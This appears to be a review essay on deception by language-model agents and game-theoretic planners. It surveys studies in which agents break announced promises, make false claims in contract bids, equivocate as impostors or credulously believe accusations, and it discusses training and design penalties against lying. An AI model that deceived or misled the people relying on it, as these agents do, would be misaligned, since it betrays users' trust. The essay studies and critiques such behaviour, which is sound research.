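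In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games with three to five players. In one game, players can put tokens into a fund that grows and is then shared equally. Everyone does well if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. The model read every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models acted differently from what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. In the games with only two actions, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to profit by doing so.

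This behavior follows the incentives, as the theory predicts when promises aren't binding. But the researchers wrote all the announcements, including the model's own, so that every model would face the same temptations. The study therefore measures whether a model will break a promise made on its behalf. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that does so would probably break its own promises too, but a speaker that dislikes lying has less reason to keep a promise it didn't make, so it might still keep its own.

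Another model, GPT-5.1, read the agents' written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and rated how aware each agent seemed to be of breaking its word, from no mention of the announcement to explicit strategic calculation. Most of the tested models usually broke their word without acknowledging it. If the written reasoning is accurate, the typical agent worked out the best action and ignored its announcement, so it did not intend to mislead. But written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the choice.

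In a longer game, the agents made their own announcements. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a network where they built industry and armies while using up a shared natural resource. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbors whom it would attack next, if anyone. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did on the following turn. Agents broke 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% when the prompt allowed lying.

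The 44% probably includes many changes of plan. An agent that announces an attack may find a turn later that its target has a larger army, or that another neighbor is threatening it. Bhandary and colleagues didn't inspect the agents' reasoning, so they can't separate these cases from lies. The extra 21 percentage points are better evidence of deliberate lying, since permission to lie gives an agent no new reason to change its plans. The permission may have weakened some resistance to lying, or the agents may have read it as a hint that they should lie.

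Most broken announcements were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack that never came, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else. Permission to lie raised the share of diversions from 17% to 34%. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements, but promises of peace could still have been unreliable if agents made few of them.

In some runs, each agent could see how often its neighbors had kept their word. In theory, such a record should discourage lying. It led agents to attack less often after promising peace, but they broke their announcements at about the same rate overall. Perhaps the agents didn't value their reputations, or a reputation for empty threats did them little harm.

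### False claims in a competition

A false claim about a present fact can't be explained by a change of plan. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 scenarios, such as technology consulting. Each agent had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which chose a winner from the bids alone, and an auditor, which saw the profiles and counted the false claims. The agents could still make false claims by mistake, but they had the correct facts in their prompts.

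Six models bid once, then reflected on the result and rewrote their own instructions. The table gives the results for agents whose prompts didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with deceptive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% | 52%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% | 40%, 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% | 44%, 56% |
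| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% | 64%, 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% | 36%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% | 54%, 70% |

The high rates of false claims fit the theory, because the client couldn't check a claim and an agent with weak abilities had little to lose by lying. Ying and colleagues also describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no alternative could displace, but a single round of revision can't establish this.

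The data also don't show that the additional deception won the contracts. False claims per session hardly changed, rising from 3.62 to 3.74 for Qwen, while Qwen's win rate rose more than fivefold. The agents may have learned other things from the first round, such as which features of a bid appealed to the client. Before the revision, permission to lie increased deception but did not reliably increase wins. In one set of longer contests between Kimi and Qwen, the reported win rate was 80% without permission and 66% with it.

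Ying and colleagues told some agents to revise their strategies towards honesty, and Gemini won every contest in that condition. But the auditor found more false claims in Gemini's and Kimi's bids than when they revised without guidance, about 5.3 per session compared with 3.7, although the claims were concentrated in fewer turns. Either these agents weren't honest, or the auditor's count increased with the length and detail of the bids. That makes it hard to compare honesty with deception as strategies.

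The agents' reflections provide better evidence of intention than their bids do. Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its reflections after the unguided revision, and Qwen in 60%. When asked whether they had deceived the client, the agents in this condition admitted every case that the auditor had found. Among agents told to improve their deception, Gemini admitted only 67% of its cases and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception, but the agents might still have been following the instruction to deceive when they answered.

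There is weak evidence that the risk of exposure reduces lying. When competing agents could question each other's claims over several turns, 80% to 92% of sessions contained a false claim, compared with 84% to 94% for single bids. Even a small drop is notable because a longer conversation offers more chances to say something false, but the agents and their opponents differed between the two settings. The same client judged all the bids, so the experiment can't show whether agents lie more to trusting clients.

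### When the prompt assigns the liar's role

In the game Among Us, a few players are impostors who secretly kill the others, called crewmates. The players meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2. A program based on Google's Gemini model sorted 34,882 statements into types of speech and types of deception.

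Of the statements coded as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocations, meaning vague or noncommittal remarks that mislead without being false. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, and 0.7% withheld relevant facts. A speaker penalized for false statements but not for vague ones would behave similarly, but so would a model that speaks vaguely whatever its role. The second explanation is plausible because the coding program, using the same categories, also labeled some statements by crewmates as equivocations, and crewmates have no reason to mislead the group.

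The prompt includes an instruction for impostors to avoid detection, which amounts to an instruction to deceive. These games therefore can't show whether the model would choose to deceive, but they can show how it deceives and how well that works. Deception didn't work noticeably well, since no type of it predicted which side would win. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger attribute to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more statements to classify.

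The coding is uncertain. On a sample of 50 statements, two people agreed on the type of deception 73% of the time. Gemini agreed with people 86% of the time and with ChatGPT only 64%. Also, 98% of all statements were proposals or requests, such as "Let's all check Electrical next". These can be part of a deception but, taken literally, they can't be lies.

### Whether the agents believe each other

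Results from Among Us depend on the listeners as well as the speakers. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured listeners' beliefs directly in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, using Werewolf, a similar game in which villagers try to identify hidden wolves. They showed 1,224 accusations from 200 games between language models to 40 openly available models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. In the role of a villager, each model read the game so far and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf). It then read the accusation and reported how much its ratings had changed.

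The table gives the average change in the rating of the accused.

| Earlier opinion of the accuser | Accuser is a villager | Accuser is a wolf | Accuser is a wolf, models of 30 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Neutral | +0.71 | +0.53 | +0.60 |
| Distrusted | +0.33 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

Yang and colleagues see the first row as evidence that models are too credulous, because they believe trusted wolves as much as trusted villagers. But a listener can't see who is a wolf, so if it trusts two accusers equally and for equally good reasons, it should believe both equally by Bayes' rule. Any mistake it made came earlier, when it decided to trust the wolf.

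The bottom row is stronger evidence of gullibility. Wolves normally know each other and seldom want to expose a partner, so an accusation from a likely wolf should make the accused look more innocent. On average, the models instead judged the accused slightly guiltier. Only the largest models judged the accused more innocent, and they also became more suspicious of the accuser. Smaller models resemble the literal listener in the planning models, which moves its belief towards any message it hears. Yang and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which might be harder to fool.

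Non-binding messages can change how agents behave. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of four games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Some of the 19,200 pairs exchanged a one-sentence message before each round. Across the games, the share of rounds in which both agents chose the more cooperative action rose by 26 to 30 percentage points when they exchanged messages.

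The result doesn't prove that the agents were gullible. A strategic listener would ignore the message and defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but these agents didn't know how many rounds they would play, and repeated play can make cooperation worthwhile. When they couldn't talk, two of the models mostly alternated between actions, even in a game where one action was always better, so the messages may simply have made their play more consistent. Lorè and colleagues measured the agents' actions, not whether their messages were true.

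### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tracked the listener's beliefs instead of only counting false statements. They tested eight models in four kinds of conversation: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for donations to charity and bargaining over a set of items. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's errors before and after the speaker's $n$ statements:

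$$\text{Misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

$\phi$ records whether each statement is true (1) or false (0), and $b^0$ and $b^n$ are the listener's beliefs about those statements before and after the conversation. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute errors. If a rival in the two-door game lies to a gullible listener, the listener's error rises from 0.5 to 1, so misalignment is 0.5. If the rival tells the truth, misalignment is −0.5.

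Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, compared with 0.67 for a count of the turns that a judging model considered deceptive. By that count, the speakers deceived in about 26% of turns without any instruction to do so. The two measures rank the tasks differently:

| Task | Turns judged deceptive | Belief misalignment, rescaled from 0 to 1 |
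|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 40% | 0.36 |
| House sale | 36% | 0.42 |
| Charity | 17% | 0.51 |
| Nutrition advice | 12% | 0.41 |

The turns judged deceptive fit the theory well, because a seller or bargainer has more to gain from misleading the listener than a nutritionist does. Misalignment doesn't follow this pattern, since it is highest for charity and lowest for bargaining. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models weren't capable enough to keep up a strategic deception while bargaining.

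If the scores were rescaled linearly, 0.5 means that the listener's beliefs became neither more nor less accurate. The average score of 0.41 would mean that these conversations left listeners slightly better informed, even though the speakers misled them on some points.

### What prompts and training change

Prompts can greatly increase deception. In the bargaining task, an instruction to deceive raised misalignment by more than 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and the larger instruction-tuned Llama model. An instruction to get the best result lowered misalignment in the same task, which would be surprising if the models used deception to win. In the house sale, an instruction to be truthful lowered a Gemma model's score from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised the larger Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.75.

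Training has effects of its own. Developers usually follow the first stage of training with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. One might expect this to make models more honest everywhere. In the nutrition task, where speaker and listener want much the same thing, the tuned versions of two Llama models misled the listener less than the untuned versions. In the house sale, they misled the listener more:

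| Llama 3.1 model | Nutrition, untuned and tuned | House sale, untuned and tuned | Bargaining, untuned and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.44, 0.13 | 0.37, 0.49 | 0.33, 0.16 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.52, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.31, 0.31 |

Results on the first two tasks suggest that tuning makes a model pursue the goal in its prompt more effectively, whether or not that requires honesty. Bargaining doesn't fit this explanation, since the agents' interests conflict but the tuned models were no more misleading than the untuned ones.

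Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller model against deception in the house sale. After each conversation, a reinforcement-learning program rewarded the seller for low belief misalignment. The trained model scored 0.11 for misalignment, 77.6% lower than the ordinary tuned version's 0.49. Its score for the sale itself fell from 0.53 to 0.40. They consider this loss insignificant, though it is a drop of about a quarter.

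The training method, rather than honesty, may have lowered the sales score. A model trained only to maximize that score also reached 0.40, while its misalignment stayed at 0.44. A simpler method, which trained the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, cut misalignment to 0.25 and kept the sales score at 0.52.

Unlike a penalty for false statements, this reward discourages half-truths as well as lies. But its effect depends on the listener used in training. This buyer believed almost everything it heard, and the researchers tested the trained seller on further conversations about houses. A seller that had learned only to make its listener's beliefs accurate would have a reason to make false statements to buyers who believed the opposite of what they heard.

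## Assumptions that decide the answer

The formal models' conclusions about when to lie depend on assumptions about the listener and the speaker that may be wrong. Similarly, a house seller who learned from one credulous buyer may misjudge the next.

### Knowing how common each type is

Suppose 20% of the speakers in the two-door game are honest, and the rival thinks that 60% of listeners are gullible. Given that belief, it should lie every time. But if only 40% are gullible, and the strategic listeners understand that the rival always lies, they open the door the speaker didn't name, and the rival wins 40% of the time. In equilibrium it would have won half the time.

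The mistake does the rival no harm if the strategic listeners don't know about it. If they assume that the rival knows the true share, they expect it to mix lies and truths, and they follow the message one time in six. Half of all listeners then follow the message (0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5), so the rival still wins half the time. A cautious rival can also toss a coin to decide whether to lie, which wins half the time whatever the listeners do. Against strategic listeners who expect lies, lying every time is better than tossing the coin only if the rival's average estimate of the gullible share is above one half.

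Experience can correct the estimate, but slowly. After 20 encounters, the rival would typically have 8 wins instead of the 12 it expected. That record is about five times as likely if 40% of listeners are gullible as if 60% are.

The models usually take these shares as given. One way to explain them is to let players copy whatever has worked for others. Capraro, Perc and Vilone simulated this in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019). In their game, the speaker rolls a die and tells the listener a number, true or false, and the listener guesses the roll. If the guess is right, both players get 0. If it is wrong, the speaker gets $x$ and the listener gets $y$, either of which may be negative. The table gives the speaker's payoff followed by the listener's.

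| | Listener believes the number | Listener picks another number |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker tells the truth | 0, 0 | $x$, $y$ |
| Speaker lies | $x$, $y$ | 0.8$x$, 0.8$y$ |

The 0.8 arises because a listener who disbelieves a lie has five numbers left to choose from, and four of them are wrong.

In each simulation, 500 to 1,000 players met at random and took either role. A player who compared results with another tended to copy the other's strategy if it had earned more. The outcome depended on whom a believed lie would help:

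| Kind of lie | Speaker | Listener | Where the population settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | loses | loses | everyone tells the truth and believes it |
| Black | gains | loses | most speakers lie and most listeners disbelieve |
| Altruistic white | loses | gains | most speakers lie and most listeners disbelieve |
| Pareto white | gains | gains | anywhere from no liars to all liars, depending on the payoffs |

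In the third row, lying can help the speaker even though the speaker loses if the listener believes the lie. These listeners want to miss the number, so they avoid whatever number the speaker names. A lie therefore gives the speaker a one-in-five chance that the listener picks the right number by accident. With Pareto white lies, both players want the listener to miss, which happens if speakers lie to believers or tell the truth to disbelievers.

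A rival's lie in the two-door game is a black lie. For such lies, the die game has a single equilibrium, in which speakers lie five times in six and listeners disbelieve just as often. (With a two-sided die, the same calculation gives one half, as in the two-door game.) The simulated populations did not settle at this equilibrium, so a speaker that relied on it would have misjudged how often others lied and disbelieved. When the listener stood to lose 0.5, players who lied and disbelieved made up about 90% of the population, and nearly all of it when the speaker's gain was large. When the speaker's gain was only about 0.01, almost everyone lied and believed. The populations may have departed from the equilibrium because players copied a whole strategy at once, so a bad way of speaking could spread because it was paired with a good way of listening.

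The simulation doesn't explain where a rival's victims come from, because players who are both honest and trusting disappear when lies are black. Capraro and colleagues assumed that sending a message doesn't lower the sender's payoff and that no one punishes lying. They cite research on a game where a needy animal signals to a relative that could give up food. Honest signals can evolve in that game if signaling lowers the signaler's payoff enough, or if animals punish dishonesty and their interests conflict only moderately.

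### A list that includes the truth

The rival in the first example could learn the true share because it had 40% on its list of possibilities. Bayes' rule needs only a small prior probability for the truth. Suppose a listener gives the speaker's true type $\mu$ a prior probability of $w$. Its overall prediction $\xi$ is an average over all the types on its list, so for any sequence of messages $h$,

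$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \ln\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side of the second inequality measures how much worse the listener has predicted the messages than someone who knew the speaker's type. With $w = 0.01$, it can't exceed 4.6, however long the sequence is, so the average shortfall per message shrinks towards zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows more generally that the predictions of such an agent converge to the true probabilities. This long-run guarantee doesn't protect a listener from a rival that tells the truth in every small round and lies in a single high-stakes one.

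If the listener gives the speaker's true type a starting probability of zero, that probability stays at zero, as it did for the level-3 rival, and the listener may become certain of something false. Suppose the listener considers only two types, a friend that tells the truth 95% of the time and a rival that does so 5% of the time, but the actual speaker tells the truth 60% of the time. In ten rounds the listener typically hears six truths and four lies. Each truth multiplies the odds that the speaker is a friend by 19 and each lie divides them by 19, so the odds rise by a factor of 361.

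In the ordinary two-door game this does no harm, since following a speaker that is right 60% of the time is still the best choice. But suppose the listener gains 1 for opening the door with the gold, loses 3 for opening the empty one, and can refuse to open either. It should then open a door only if it is more than 75% sure the gold is there. The listener expects the message to be true 95% of the time, so it follows the message and expects to earn 0.8 per round. Since the message is true only 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 per round on average.

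Adding the missing type to the list doesn't necessarily solve the problem when the other agent is also reasoning. A listener that adds the level-3 rival will respond differently to messages, and a rival that anticipates this will behave in a way that still isn't on the list. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) states it as a search for a set of strategies, and a prior over that set, such that every player's best strategy under the prior is also in the set.

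*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that such a set exists. It uses reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. Agents with a reflective oracle can give positive probability to other agents as powerful as themselves, which a level-2 listener can't do. No real program has a reflective oracle, but an agent can instead test whether any type on its list fits the evidence, as the ℵ-IPOMDP does, and stop relying on the list if none does.

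### More than one listener

Nearly all of these models have one speaker and one listener. Adding a second listener can change whether the speaker lies to the first, even if neither listener cares what the other does. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows this in a game that closely resembles the two-door game. Let $v_1$ be what the speaker gains if the first listener finds the gold rather than opening the empty door when the gold is on the left, and $v_2$ the same gain when it is on the right. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the speaker's corresponding gains from the second listener's choice.

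In private, the speaker can be honest with the first listener in equilibrium only if neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ is negative. In public, both listeners hear the same word, so the conditions are

$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0$$

If the speaker would be honest with each listener in private, it can also be honest in public. But it may be honest in public with listeners it would lie to in private:

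| Case | $v_1, v_2$ | $w_1, w_2$ | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | both | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | the first | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | the first | no |
| Mutual discipline | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | neither | yes |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | neither | no |

Under one-sided discipline, a speaker tells its rival the truth because a friend is also listening and matters more to the speaker. Under subversion, the rival matters more, so the friend learns nothing. Letters of recommendation may be an example of subversion, since a referee may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

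Under mutual discipline, the speaker wants the first listener to open the left door and the second to open the right door, wherever the gold is, so neither would believe the speaker in private. Similarly, a company may want bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. If it has to tell both the same thing, its incentives to overstate and understate its profits can offset each other, so both can believe what it says.

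Even a speaker that could be honest in public may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. If each thinks they have about an even chance, both may stay, but if they knew the truth, one would leave.

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the theory on 48 students. With payoffs that produce mutual discipline, speakers told the truth 43% of the time to one listener in private and 63% to the other, but 94% in public. Under subversion, honesty towards the friendly listener fell from 97% in private to 80% in public, whereas the theory predicts a fall to 50%.

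The listeners found the public games harder. Under one-sided discipline, 92% of messages were true, but the listener whose interests conflicted with the speaker's followed them only 17% of the time. These listeners seem to have considered their own conflict with the speaker but overlooked the other listener's effect on the speaker. They made this mistake less often with practice. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, by Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (which shares its main title with the original theory paper), reports another experiment in which a public audience also made speakers more honest, but much less than predicted.

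A planner with several neighbors has to consider every combination of messages it might receive. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems* (Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues, 2022) applies the CIPOMDP to simulated robots that fight wildfires and sometimes leave to refill their tanks. A robot can say that its tank is full, nearly empty or empty, or say nothing. With three neighbors and two possible observations, each choice of action and message can lead to 2 × 4³ = 128 situations. With ten neighbors, the number is about two million.

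A related thesis, Kakarlapudi's *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2021), reduces the problem by assuming that it matters only how many robots take each action, not which ones. If twenty robots each choose among three actions, there are about 3.5 billion combinations but only 231 possible tallies. The planner can then model a few neighbors and assume that the rest behave like them. The thesis reports experiments with two, three and four robots.

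Messages make this shortcut less useful, because a robot can't interpret a message from a robot it doesn't model. Kakarlapudi therefore divided the robots into closed groups whose members model and talk to only one another. A listener in such a group could still learn that a particular member lies, but it couldn't judge a warning from outside the group.

### Limits on computation

Even with two agents, finding the best plan can be impractical. Gmytrasiewicz notes that solving a CIPOMDP is PSPACE-hard if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case exactly, but value iteration can approximate the answer.

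Modeling the other agent requires more computation. If an agent considers up to $M$ models at each of $l$ levels, it has to solve about $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models at each of three levels make 1,000 problems. Messages also multiply the agent's options. With three actions and ten messages, it has 30 combinations to compare at every step.

Practical planners therefore simplify. Kakarlapudi and colleagues tested robots that reasoned at level 1, looked ten steps ahead, simulated 1,000 possible futures before each decision, and represented their beliefs with a sample of 50 possible situations. Robots that could talk did better than silent ones in two of the three test settings. They did worse in the third because talking encouraged them to attack a large fire that needed all three robots, and one often ran out of supplies before they could put it out.

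Shortcuts like these can change when an agent lies. An agent that looks only ten steps ahead ignores any damage to its credibility after that, so it lies too readily. Sampling can also bring back the problem of a missing type. If 2% of speakers are rivals and a listener draws 50 independent samples, there is a 36% chance that it draws no rivals. The listener then treats rivals as impossible, even though its designer gave them a positive prior probability.

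### When only payoffs discourage lying

With no penalty for lying, Gmytrasiewicz's planner lies whenever it expects any gain. If the chance $F$ that the listener will follow the rival's message is 0.51, the rival lies to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points.

Cooperating agents can lie for the same reason. The firefighting robots shared their rewards, and at first they truthfully reported full tanks. Later, their messages matched what they planned to do more closely than what was in their tanks. Each robot assumed its neighbors would take "full" to mean that it was about to fight the largest fire, so it said "full" when it wanted help there. This helped the robots work together, but it would have misinformed another robot that needed to know how much suppressant was left.

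A designer who wants a more honest planner can subtract a penalty $c$ from its reward whenever it sends a message that differs from its belief. Alternatively, the designer can prohibit such messages by removing them from the planner's options in advance.

The main argument for a prohibition is that it doesn't depend on the stakes or on the planner's predictions. Suppose $c$ is 1.5, $F$ is 0.9 and the rival earns $x$ if it wins. Ignoring the discount for delay, a lie gains the rival $0.8x$, so it lies once $x$ is above about 1.9. A designer who didn't foresee such a large prize will have set the cost too low. The planner may also overestimate $F$ and lie when the expected gain is actually less than $c$. And if the planner doesn't always choose the best option, a cost only makes lies less likely, while a prohibition rules them out however badly it chooses. In the earlier example, a rival with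 a lying cost of 1.5 that chose rather unreliably ($\lambda = 1$) still lied 38% of the time.

A ban on lying can also benefit the speaker if listeners know about it. With a bias of 0.05, an engineer who can't lie and has to give an exact figure has an average loss of 0.0025. That is about half the loss with Kartik's lying cost at $k = 1$, because the engineer no longer exaggerates and so avoids that cost. The same ban hurts a known rival. If it has to name a door, it must name the right one, and its average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

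The case for a lying cost rather than a ban is that some lies protect the listener, such as one that steers it away from a trapped door. A friendly speaker with a lying cost below 1 will still tell that lie and save the listener from losing 1. If the speaker can't lie, it can stay silent, but the listener will then toss a coin and lose 0.5 on average. A warning about the trap would be better than a lie or silence, if the language has words for it and the listener believes them. The need for protective lies therefore depends partly on what else the speaker can say.

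The designer can also penalize a small exaggeration less than a dangerous falsehood, but this encourages the slight exaggerations found in Kartik's model. A fixed penalty for every lie avoids this, but it discourages a harmless rounding error as much as a serious lie.

Neither approach rules out half-truths and other ways to mislead without lying. A rival that expects questions can avoid looking behind the doors so it can truthfully say it doesn't know. To discourage these tactics, the designer could combine the prohibition with a reward for making the listener's beliefs more accurate. The rival would then have a reason to look and to answer truthfully. If the listener did the opposite of what it heard, the rival would have a reason to stay silent.
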